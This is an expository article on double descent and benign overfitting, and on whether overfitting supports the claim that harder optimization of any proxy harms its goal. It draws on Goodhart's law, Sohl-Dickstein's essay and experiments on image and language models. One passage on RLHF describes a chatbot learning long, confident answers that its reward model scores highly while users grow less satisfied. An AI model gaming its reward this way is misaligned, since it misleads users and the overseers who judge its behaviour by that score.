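# Double Descent, Benign Overfitting and Whether Optimizing a Proxy Harder Makes Things Worse

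## Overfitting, Goodhart's law and the claim that links them

Overfitting happens when a statistical model matches its training data too closely, including the random errors, and predicts new data worse as a result. Goodhart's law is a maxim from economics that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Machine-learning researchers often treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. Some treat it as the model case, understood well enough to offer lessons about exam targets, monetary policy or the training of advanced AI. Large neural networks have made that view harder to defend, because they often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well. As they grow, their error on new data can fall, rise to a peak and fall again, a pattern called double descent.

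### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

A learning algorithm takes a set of examples, each pairing an input with its correct answer, and searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. The training error is the rule's average mistake on those examples. The user cares about the test error, the average mistake on new examples from the same source, but the algorithm can only work on the training error because the new examples aren't available yet. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) traces the challenge of machine learning to this mismatch. In the terms of Goodhart's law, accuracy on the training examples is the proxy, the measurable score that the algorithm optimizes, and accuracy on new data is the true objective, or goal. The discrepancy is the proxy's value minus the goal's value, which here is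 how much more accurate the model is on the training examples than on new data.

Four measurements are enough to show how a better score on the proxy can go with a worse result on the goal. Suppose the true rule is y = x, and an instrument measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. It reads one unit too high at 1 and one unit too low at 2, so the readings are 0, 2, 1 and 3. The table compares three kinds of curve, each fitted to minimize mean squared error on the four readings. The test error is the mean squared distance from the true rule at the halfway points 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

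| Curve | Adjustable parameters | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, y = 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| Straight line, y = 0.3 + 0.8x | 2 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Cubic through all four readings | 4 | 0 | 1.04 |

Training error falls with each row of the table, while test error falls and then rises. The cubic passes through every reading, but to do so it has to swing away from the true values elsewhere. At x = 0.5 it gives 1.75 instead of 0.5, and at x = 4, just outside the data, it gives 14 instead of 4. On the halfway points it does worse than the constant, which ignores x.

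The standard explanation imagines repeating the measurements many times with fresh errors and fitting a new curve each time. For squared error, the expected test error then splits exactly into three parts:

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the average of all those curves and the true rule. Variance is the scatter of the individual curves around their average. Noise is the randomness in new answers that no rule could predict, and the table leaves it out by comparing each curve with the true rule. The constant has high bias because it sits too high on the left and too low on the right, whatever the errors are. The cubic has no bias because the errors cancel over many repetitions, but any single cubic may be far from the true rule.

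Capacity is a model's flexibility, which Belkin and colleagues identify with its number of parameters. According to the textbooks, bias falls and variance rises as capacity grows, so test error falls and then rises in a U shape. The split of test error into bias, variance and noise is algebra and always holds, but the U also depends on bias and variance changing in this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that double descent leaves the decomposition intact, but that the U is incomplete once a model can fit its training data exactly. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that earlier studies of double descent had examined only total test error, which can fall while variance is still rising, so testing the textbook account requires measuring bias and variance separately.

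Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the noise. A model reaches the interpolation threshold when it is just able to do this; for a polynomial through four readings, that takes four parameters. A model with more parameters than it needs to interpolate is overparameterized. Belkin and colleagues quote a standard textbook's statement that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", and they say this view is still widely accepted. They contrast it with ordinary practice in deep learning, where engineers deliberately choose networks large enough to reach zero training error easily. These networks are often very accurate on new data, and in some experiments their accuracy is close to the best achievable even when the training data has been heavily corrupted.

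### What Goodhart's law states

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when the law got its name, and he recalls the episode behind it in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). Research at the Bank in 1970 had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money the public holds, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending, since a stable relationship meant that interest rates alone could keep money growth in check. It dropped the controls in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relationship for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, had broken down. Goodhart thinks the new regime caused much of the breakdown by encouraging banks to compete for deposits. Similar relationships failed in most developed countries at about that time, and the worst failure almost always involved the measure of money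 that the central bank had picked as its indicator. Goodhart turned this pattern into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia in 1975.

Goodhart's law originally stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed ..." The version most people know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

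Neither sentence mentions the goal getting worse. If exam results stop tracking what pupils learn, the pupils may still be learning as much as before. In a weak Goodhart effect, further optimization of the proxy stops helping the goal, while in a strong one it makes the goal worse. Even after a strong effect, the goal can still be above its level before any optimization.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four ways it can happen:

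- Regressional: selecting for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in the proxy.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the connection between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the connection.

Overfitting looks most like the regressional variant, since choosing the curve with the lowest training error also selects for fit to chance features of the sample. Manheim and Garrabrant's example from machine learning is instead underfitting, where the model has too little capacity, and they use it to illustrate the extremal variant. A modeller assumes a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range, and selection then moves to a region where those terms matter. The adversarial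 variant has no counterpart in curve fitting, because the data do not change in response to the curve fitted to them.

### The argument from overfitting to every proxy

The reasoning that leads from overfitting to proxies in general has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training error is a proxy for test error.
2. Optimizing training error too far raises test error.
3. Other proxies behave toward their goals as training error behaves toward test error.
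4. So harder optimization of any proxy eventually harms its goal.

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein stated this most clearly in an essay, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022). His example for premise 1 is an image classifier. He wants it to label a test set accurately, but training on the test set would be cheating, so he trains on a different set of images as a proxy dataset. Gradient-based training also can't target accuracy directly, because accuracy is not differentiable, so he minimizes a smooth loss function as a proxy objective.

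At first, the proxy and the goal improve together. Then the goal stops improving, and if training continues, it often gets worse while the proxy keeps improving. Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law, which says that if people effectively optimize a measure, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse", and much worse than if they had done nothing. This is a stricter condition than a strong Goodhart effect, because the goal must also finish below its starting level. The cubic in the table would meet it if the constant is taken as the starting point.

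For premise 3 he offers a list of cases, including standardized tests that lead schools to drill for the test and cash bonuses for publications that lead to paper mills. He calls these examples "possibly facile", and he treats overfitting as an analogy whose usefulness depends on whether its remedies transfer. This is the least supported part of the argument, because the list illustrates what premise 3 would mean if it were true, but nobody has measured whether the goal in those cases follows anything like a test-error curve.

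Sohl-Dickstein is more careful about mechanism. The optimizer's curse, a familiar statistical effect, explains why the option that scores best on a noisy measure tends to be worse than its score suggests. He notes in a footnote that this accounts for a growing gap between the score and the goal, but not for the goal getting worse in absolute terms. To explain the worsening, he points to model capacity, particularly capacity that too closely matches the complexity of the task.

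His demonstration fits three models to the same ten data points. With 4 parameters, the curve passes smoothly near the points but cannot hit them all. With 10 parameters, it has just enough to hit all ten, but it takes extreme values everywhere else, so its predictions for new inputs would be extremely poor. With 10,000 parameters, it hits every point and runs smoothly between them. Belkin and colleagues had published a similar picture four years earlier, also with ten points. Both of their models were past the threshold, one with 40 random features and the other with 4,000. The larger model gave the smoother curve, and the overall size of its coefficients, suitably scaled, was about 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model.

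Sohl-Dickstein draws two opposite remedies from the demonstration. One is to restrict capacity so that the system cannot overfit. Outside machine learning, he suggests limits on campaign finance, on the size of lobbying groups and on the parameters or computing power of any AI system. The other is to increase capacity until improving on the proxy no longer worsens performance on the goal. His examples include investing in basic research on clean energy, abolishing all privacy so that everyone can trust everyone else (which he calls dystopian) and using the largest possible AI model in every situation. He writes that increasing capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning, but he thinks that "blindly making them better at pursuing misaligned goals" is a terrible idea for institutions.

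In a further footnote, Sohl-Dickstein qualifies the advice about the largest possible model. He notes that the capabilities of a sufficiently strong AI might be limited by the laws of physics rather than by its computing power or dataset size. Readers who worry about misaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a very capable system with the wrong goals, may therefore find "no comfort" in the remedy. He does not explain why, but presumably the remedy requires far more capacity than the task demands, and a task as large as the physical world leaves no such surplus. He does not extend the improvement seen in very large networks to misaligned advanced AI, although he based his analogy on the overfitting seen in smaller ones.

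The words "too far" in premise 2 are also ambiguous, because more optimization can mean different things. It can mean more capacity, as in the U-shaped curve and the ten-point demonstration. It can mean training a model of fixed size for longer. Early stopping addresses this by halting training once error on held-out data begins to rise, and Sohl-Dickstein considers it the single most effective protection against catastrophic overfitting. More optimization can also mean greater selection strength, a stricter choice among finished candidates, as when a funder pays only the highest-scoring schools. Evidence about capacity does not necessarily apply to training time or selection strength.

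### Two samples of one task, or two objectives

One objection to premise 3 comes from people who train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then trains to score well with the reward model. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert separates two failures that can look identical on a chart, with one line rising while the other falls. In overfitting, accuracy rises on the training data and falls on held-out data, but both numbers measure the same task on different examples. In overoptimization, the metric itself "was never quite right", as Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts it. The language model scores better with the reward model, even on validation data,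 while actual users become less satisfied.

An overfitted model's score drops on fresh examples, so new data reveals the problem at once. New data won't reveal that a chatbot has learned to give long, confident answers if the reward model scores such answers highly on every prompt. In overfitting, the gap between the proxy and the goal is estimation error, which comes from a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. A gap that remains with unlimited data, because the proxy measures the wrong thing, is misspecification. Sohl-Dickstein's image classifier involves both kinds of substitution, since training images stand in for test images and a smooth loss stands in for accuracy. He treats them as one problem, and much of the appeal of premise 3 depends on that.

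The two failures can overlap in practice. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and can overfit them, so part of its distance from human judgment is ordinary estimation error. Lambert lists this among several possible sources of failure and says it is an open question which of them produce the symptoms engineers see. Lambert keeps the two failures apart but is no less pessimistic, stating in the lecture that "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it". This is also the conclusion of the numbered argument, but Lambert supports it with experience of reward models rather than with overfitting.

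### The difficulty that double descent raises

Double descent shows that premise 2, that optimizing training error too far raises test error, is false as a general statement about capacity. Past the interpolation threshold, training error stays at zero, but test error keeps changing as capacity grows, and Belkin and colleagues found that it typically drops below the lowest point of the classical U-shaped curve. The premise does hold more narrowly, since test error tends to be high when capacity is only just sufficient for interpolation. Adding capacity beyond the threshold may not even count as optimizing the proxy harder, because training error cannot fall any further. The extra capacity changes which of the many models with zero training error the training method selects.

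This creates a problem for anyone who generalizes from training error to other proxies. If exam targets and reward models behave like training error, an institution that has damaged its goal by optimizing a proxy hard might repair the damage by optimizing it even harder, and few people who invoke Goodhart's law believe that. If they behave differently, because their discrepancy comes from misspecification and not from a small sample, then neither the success of large neural networks nor the failure of small overfitted ones is evidence about what happens when they are optimized harder. Anyone who wants to treat overfitting as a warning about other proxies, without also treating double descent as reassurance, needs to identify a feature that those proxies share with training error near the interpolation threshold but not far beyond it.

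## Double descent in experiments

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained the same image classifiers twice, once on correct labels and once on labels drawn at random. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Training on the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. In both runs, the networks below reached a training accuracy of at least 99.8%. Since the random labels have no connection with the images, the networks could fit them only by memorizing them.

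| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, correct labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Guessing would score 10%. For the Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with correct labels and about 90 with random ones, although the architecture, training method and proxy score were the same. With correct labels, test accuracy also differed by more than 30 points between networks with similar numbers of parameters and perfect training accuracy. A network with a perfect training score can therefore do very well or very badly on new data.

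The runs in the table used no explicit regularization, which is any addition to training that discourages complicated fits. Adding weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and randomly cropped copies of the training images raised Inception's test accuracy to 89.05%, but the network reached most of that accuracy without them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for keeping the discrepancy small.

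*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels count against one defense of the textbook account, which is that these networks are effectively simple whatever their parameter count. A simple class of rules could not match 50,000 arbitrary labels, so it would have had high training error on them. The networks can represent terrible rules as well as good ones, and something about the data and the training method leads them to a good one when the labels are real.

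Zhang and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the correct labels with random ones. The networks fitted every mixture perfectly, and their test error rose steadily as they memorized more wrong labels, approaching the 90% expected from random guessing.

### Test error as models grow

Belkin and colleagues varied the size of the model and plotted test error on both sides of the interpolation threshold. Their cleanest case is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so fitting it only means solving for the second layer's coefficients. They fitted such networks to 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Test error fell at first, then climbed to a peak at 10,000 random features, one for each training example, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error dropped quickly below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest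 in the limit of infinitely many features. They found the same shape of curve with photographs, house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts.

Belkin and colleagues then trained both layers of an ordinary network on 4,000 digits. The threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, because the network has to match ten outputs on every example. A network of that size is small, with about 50 units in its hidden layer. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, gave a similar curve, but its horizontal axis combined two measures of size, first the number of leaves on a tree, which was increased until the tree fitted the data, and then the number of trees. Later critics disputed this choice of axis.

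Textbooks missed the peak even though it is common. Belkin and colleagues suggest this is because classical statistics usually worked with a small, fixed set of features and so never approached the threshold, while more flexible methods almost always used regularization. In neural networks, the peak occupies a narrow range of sizes that is easy to skip over, and engineers normally stop training before it can form.

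*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back about three decades, at least to the physicist Manfred Opper, who studied learning with the methods of statistical mechanics. A recent review by Huang and Deng, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), describes the peak in test error by comparing the interpolation threshold to a phase transition, at which the variance of the fitted model diverges.

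### Size, training time and data in deep networks

Belkin and colleagues used shallow networks in their experiments. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same pattern in the kinds of deep network engineers were then using. They trained two families of image classifier, ResNet18 and a five-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to translate German and English into other languages. Within each family they varied the size of the network by changing the width of its layers. In many runs they added label noise, giving each training label a fixed probability of being permanently switched to a randomly chosen wrong one.

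To compare these experiments, they needed a measure of capacity that takes account of training as well as size. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n random examples ≤ ε }

T is the whole training procedure, including the architecture, the optimizer and the number of training steps. The tolerance ε is a small number, set to 0.1 in the paper. Suppose a network can fit 20,000 CIFAR-10 images after a short run and 80,000 after a long one. Its parameter count is the same, but its effective model complexity has quadrupled. If the training set has 50,000 images, the longer run takes the network past the interpolation threshold.

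Nakkiran and colleagues propose that test error depends on how this number compares with n, the number of training examples used. If it is well below or well above n, any change that increases it should reduce test error. If it is close to n, in the critical region, an increase may help or hurt. They acknowledge that they have no formal definition of "well below" and "well above" and do not fully understand what determines the width of the critical region. A result that contradicts the hypothesis can therefore always be explained by placing it inside that region. The measure puts capacity and training time on one scale, so it covers two of the three meanings of "more optimization". It does not cover the third, selection strength, because choosing among finished candidates does not change how many examples a training procedure can fit.

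The hypothesis implies three ways to cross the threshold, and the experiments showed a peak in test error with each. The simplest is to make the network larger. For ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test error reached a local peak at the width where the networks could just fit the training set, then fell again as they got wider.

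Training a network of fixed size for longer can also cross the threshold. With 20% label noise, the result depended on the size of the ResNet18:

- In small networks, which never fitted the training data, test error fell throughout training.
- In medium-sized networks, which only just managed to fit it, test error fell and then rose, so it was best to stop early.
- In large networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again.

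The large networks contradict the common rule of thumb that once held-out error begins to rise, further training will only increase it. In some runs with 10% label noise, the error was lower at the end of training than at its first minimum.

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels switched, and tracked the clean and noisy examples separately. The largest network learned only the clean examples during its first 100 epochs. Between 100 and about 7,000 epochs it memorized the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. The test loss then began to fall again before the network had finished fitting the training set. The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs, ten times as long as the largest, and ended up fitting the wrong labels about as well, but their test loss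 never fell a second time.

Fitting the noise completely is therefore not enough to produce a second descent. It is less clear why the large network showed one. It had six hidden layers, while the others had four and two, and the extra layers also gave it more parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count. Kubo and colleagues found that its hidden layers came to respond differently to clean and mislabeled images of the same class, but the middle-sized network separated them to a comparable degree without showing a second descent.

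The third way to cross the threshold is to change the amount of data. A network that comfortably interpolates 4,000 examples may only just be able to interpolate 18,000. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation models of many sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentence pairs, with no added noise. For most sizes, the larger dataset gave better translations. But it also moved the peak toward larger models, because fitting more sentences takes more capacity. For models in an intermediate range of sizes, the shift in the peak outweighed the benefit of more data, and training on 4.5 times as much data gave a worse test loss. On CIFAR-10, the two effects canceled out over a range of model sizes, and for those models four times as many images brought no improvement.

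The sample of 18,000 sentences was a more accurate proxy for the language as a whole than the sample of 4,000. A model that fitted the larger sample exactly still did worse than one trained on the smaller sample, because fitting the extra sentences used all of the model's capacity.

### What enlarges the peak and what removes it

Label noise has the clearest effect. The table gives the results of Nakkiran and colleagues for networks trained to completion without weight decay. SGD and Adam are standard optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training.

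| Data | Network | Added label noise | Peak as size grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer convolutional, SGD | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer convolutional, Adam | None | Yes | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer convolutional, SGD | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
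| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer convolutional | None | Yes | No |
| Translation | Transformer | None | Yes | No |

A peak over training time appeared only where the experimenters had corrupted the labels, but a peak over model size could also appear without this corruption, both in the harder tasks and in convolutional networks trained with Adam on clean CIFAR-10. For ResNet18s on clean CIFAR-10, the curve flattened near the threshold instead of peaking. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues' blog post *Deep Double Descent* describes the peak without added noise as "much smaller and easy to miss". The most dramatic pictures of double descent come from datasets with deliberately wrong labels, which matters when citing it as evidence about ordinary practice.

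Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, repeated the comparison with small networks on MNIST and larger ones on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, more noise gave a higher peak. MNIST had a very small peak even with no added noise, which they attribute to mistakes in the original labels. They also compared the hidden layers of networks trained on clean and noisy labels by checking whether images that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. In very large networks, moderate noise hardly affected the hidden layers, and most of the damage was in the final layer, which turns hidden features into class scores. This suggests a large network can store wrong labels without spoiling most of what it has learned about the images.

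Nakkiran and colleagues treat noise as a convenient way to make a task harder for the network to represent, so noise itself may not be the root cause. A complicated but deterministic pattern of label changes, they note, would have the same effect on the network as random noise. They call this model misspecification, meaning that the true rule does not fit the family of models. Misspecification is different from using a proxy that measures the wrong quantity. Their informal explanation is that at the threshold effectively only one setting of the network fits the training data, so that setting must fit every irregularity, whereas many settings of a larger network fit the data. They support this with an experiment that combined the votes of five networks trained on separately corrupted labels. Voting helped most near the threshold, where individual networks are most sensitive to the noise.

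Early stopping usually removes the peak. If training ends before the network fits its data, its effective model complexity never reaches the number of examples, and the hypothesis predicts no peak. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where test error still rose and then fell as network size increased, even when each network was stopped at its best point. They found no case in which more data hurt under optimal early stopping. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same research, limits the effect to training without early stopping or regularization.

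For regularization there is a proof, although only for a simple model. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied ridge regression, which fits a linear rule by minimizing the squared training error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

‖Xβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

X contains the training inputs, y the answers and β the coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They assumed that the true rule is linear, with coefficients β*, that the d input variables are independent and equally spread, and that the answers contain random noise of variance σ². The best penalty is then λ = dσ²/‖β*‖², whatever the number of examples, and the expected test error is

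σ² + E[ Σᵢ σ² / (γᵢ² + λ) ]

where the sum has d terms. Each γᵢ measures how much the training inputs vary along one direction. When there are about as many examples as variables, some directions have hardly any variation. Without a penalty their terms are σ²/γᵢ², which can be enormous, and the result is a peak. With the penalty the denominator can never fall below λ. An additional example can only increase the γᵢ, or leave them as they are, so every term shrinks or stays the same and more data never hurts.

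In one of their examples, d is 500, σ is 0.5 and the true coefficients have a total size of 1. The best λ is then 125, and the expected test error never exceeds 1.25, the error from always predicting zero. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar theorem for model size, where the model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs onto fewer dimensions. With the best penalty for each size, larger models are never worse.

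The theorem's conclusion can fail when its assumptions don't hold. In one counterexample, the inputs have two directions, one free of noise and the other very noisy, and the same penalty applies to both. Adding a second training example slightly raises the expected test error of the best-tuned rule, from under 8.157 to over 8.179. For neural networks, the evidence is only experimental. In five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, test error fell almost continuously as the networks grew, provided the weight decay was well chosen. The best amount was different for each size, so an engineer who tuned it for one network and reused it for the rest could still run into the peak in test error.

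### Whether interpolation is best or only tolerable

The experiments support the claim that, for a sufficiently large network, fitting all the training data is often much less harmful than textbooks predicted. Double descent is sometimes taken to mean, more strongly, that a network should train until it fits everything. But Belkin and colleagues found the improvement beyond the threshold by comparing models of different sizes, which doesn't show whether a given large model should train all the way to interpolation.

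In ridge regression, interpolation is never optimal when the data are noisy. The best penalty λ is zero only if the noise variance σ² is zero, and a rule fitted with a positive penalty does not pass exactly through noisy training points. Interpolation can still come close to the best result if the penalty makes little difference.

Early stopping has given mixed results for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues saw no potential benefit from it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network trained without regularization reached a test accuracy of 63.16% but finished at 59.80%. With weight decay alone, it reached 72.57% and finished at 67.18%. These gaps of three to five points somewhat overstate the benefit, because the best stopping point was picked using the test set. Nakkiran and colleagues found that optimal early stopping on translation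 gave a much lower test loss than training to completion.

Some of the noisy CIFAR-10 runs ended with error below their first minimum, so stopping as soon as the error began to rise would have given a worse network. An engineer can instead save the network at regular intervals and keep the one with the lowest held-out error. This will do at least about as well as always keeping the last network, because the last is among the candidates. Similarly, a tuned penalty will do at least about as well as no penalty, because tuning can set it to zero.

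Both methods depend on held-out examples, which are a direct sample of the goal, and training error could not replace them.

### Language models

Most evidence for double descent comes from networks that pass over the same data hundreds or thousands of times. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, involves far fewer passes. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and suggests early stopping and the choice of optimizer as possible reasons. A simpler reason is probably that the models in these studies cannot memorize their training data.

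Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much language models can store by training small transformers, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorization. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits in total. As the datasets grew, the amount each model stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,600 sequences.

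The figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this kind of measurement on a different family of transformers, using random labels, and obtained about 0.8 bits per parameter. In both studies, though, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Morris and colleagues then replaced the random tokens with web text, from which a model can learn general patterns as well as memorize. They measured memorization as the number of bits the trained model saves in encoding a passage, beyond those already saved by a reference model with broad knowledge of such text. Test loss got worse as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, then dropped rapidly once the data exceeded it. They theorize that a model without room to store passages individually has to save space by learning what they have in common. These experiments made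 many passes over limited text. In the random-token runs, each model processed about two billion sequences, so it would have seen a dataset of 4 million about 500 times.

This peak is in the same place as the one in the image experiments, but the models cross it in the opposite direction. In Belkin and colleagues' curves, the model grows while the data stay fixed, and the second descent begins when the model can fit all the data. Here the second descent begins when a model of fixed size is given more data than it can fit. Improvement beyond the peak in language models is therefore not evidence for interpolation.

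In large-scale pretraining, the data far exceed the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues give the example of a version of Llama 3, released by Meta in 2024, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model has capacity for about 0.002 bits per token, whereas even a good language model's uncertainty about the next token is typically a bit or more. They put current models in general at 100 tokens per parameter or more, and at 100 the capacity is still only 0.036 bits per token. The 3.6-bit estimate comes from models several hundred times smaller than the Llama model, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

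Repeating the text does not move the threshold either, because a second pass adds nothing new to store. By the same estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 29 billion bits. If each token carries one bit that the model cannot predict, the threshold is at about 29 billion tokens of distinct text, roughly a five-hundredth of what Llama 3 had. A developer who ran short of text and repeated trillions of tokens several times would still be far above it. The extra passes might open a gap between training and test loss, but that would be ordinary overfitting, with no reason to expect a second descent.

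Another of their experiments supports this. They tried to use a model's loss on a passage to tell whether the passage had been in its training set. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about 171 million sequences, they scored 54.6 on a scale where guessing scores 50. This result is for the average passage in text without duplicates, and a model may still memorize a passage word for word if it recurs many times in the training data.

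When a model sees each passage once, its loss on that passage just before learning from it is in effect a test loss. The proxy is then almost the same as the goal of predicting new text from the same source, which leaves little estimation error for either the classical curve or double descent to describe. Later stages of training use much smaller datasets. The preference labels in 100,000 comparisons contain at most 100,000 bits, so a reward model with billions of parameters has ample room to memorize them, though whether it does depends on how long it trains.

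## Why fitting noisy data exactly can be harmless

Linear regression shows the same peak and second descent as neural networks, and it is simple enough that we can trace what happens to the noise. A linear model multiplies each of p input features by a coefficient and adds up the results. Fitting n training examples exactly means solving n equations in p unknowns, so the interpolation threshold is at p = n. Least squares finds the closest fit when p < n, and there are infinitely many exact solutions when p > n.

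The standard choice among them is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients:

β̂ = the b with the smallest ‖b‖² among those with Xb = y

Here X and y are the same as in ridge regression, whose solution approaches this one as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent also reaches this solution if every coefficient starts at zero.

### Huge coefficients at the threshold, small ones beyond it

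Suppose the correct answer is always 0, but measurement errors have changed the answers of two training examples to +1 and −1. The examples have two features each, with values (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). They differ only in the second feature, and only slightly, so fitting both answers exactly requires a large coefficient on that feature. The only exact solution gives the first feature a coefficient of 0 and the second a coefficient of 10. If the features of new examples are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error on those examples is the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 100, even though each measurement error had size 1.

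If we add 100 features that each equal 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, the minimum-norm solution gives each of them a coefficient of about 0.01 and hardly uses the original two. The model still reproduces both wrong answers, because in each training example the 100 small contributions have the same sign and add to 1 or −1. In a new example their signs are random and they mostly cancel, so the expected squared error is about 0.01.

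Real features don't line up this neatly, but when they far outnumber the examples, many small adjustments can usually combine to fit a given error. At the threshold the model lacks this flexibility, and fitting the noise along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary takes huge coefficients, like the 10 above.

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, describe this as noise entering an amplifier. They reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature from up to 200 sensors, with a model made of 100 typical temperature patterns, and tried 16 combinations of design choices. The error could spike, usually near 100 sensors, if the readings contained measurement noise or real temperature patterns outside the 100. With neither present, 100 sensors were enough to reconstruct the map perfectly. Regularization removed the spike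 in every case. The threshold, where there are as many sensors as patterns, is therefore harmless by itself, and accurate readings can cause the same spike as noisy ones if the model cannot represent them. Engineers often use exactly as many sensors as patterns, which Klishin and colleagues identify as the worst possible choice.

### A second descent that loses to the small model

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the test error of the minimum-norm solution when both n and p are large. In their simplest case the features are independent with variance 1, and the true rule is linear in those same features. Write g for p/n, the ratio of parameters to data, s² for the variance of the noise, and r² for the sum of the squared true coefficients. The excess error, meaning test error beyond the noise in the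 new answers themselves, is

s²g/(1 − g) when g < 1

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) when g > 1

Below the threshold, all the excess error comes from noise. Above it, the noise term shrinks as g grows, but the training examples cover only n of the p directions in which the inputs can vary. The minimum-norm solution has no component in the other directions, so it misses a fraction 1 − 1/g of the signal. The table gives the results for s² = 1 and r² = 5, along with the expected sum of squared coefficients that Hastie and colleagues derive.

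| g | Excess error from missed signal | Excess error from noise | Total | Squared size of fitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 1.25 |

At g = 1 the noise term is infinite, and Huang and Deng compare this divergence to a phase transition. Beyond this threshold the error descends a second time, but only to about 3.5, near g = 1.8, whereas the model with half as many parameters as examples has an error of 1. As g increases further, the fitted coefficients shrink toward zero, so the error rises toward 5, the error from always predicting 0. The fitted model is worse than always predicting 0 between g = 0.83 and g = 1.25, and if the noise is at least as strong as the signal, this is true of every interpolating model.

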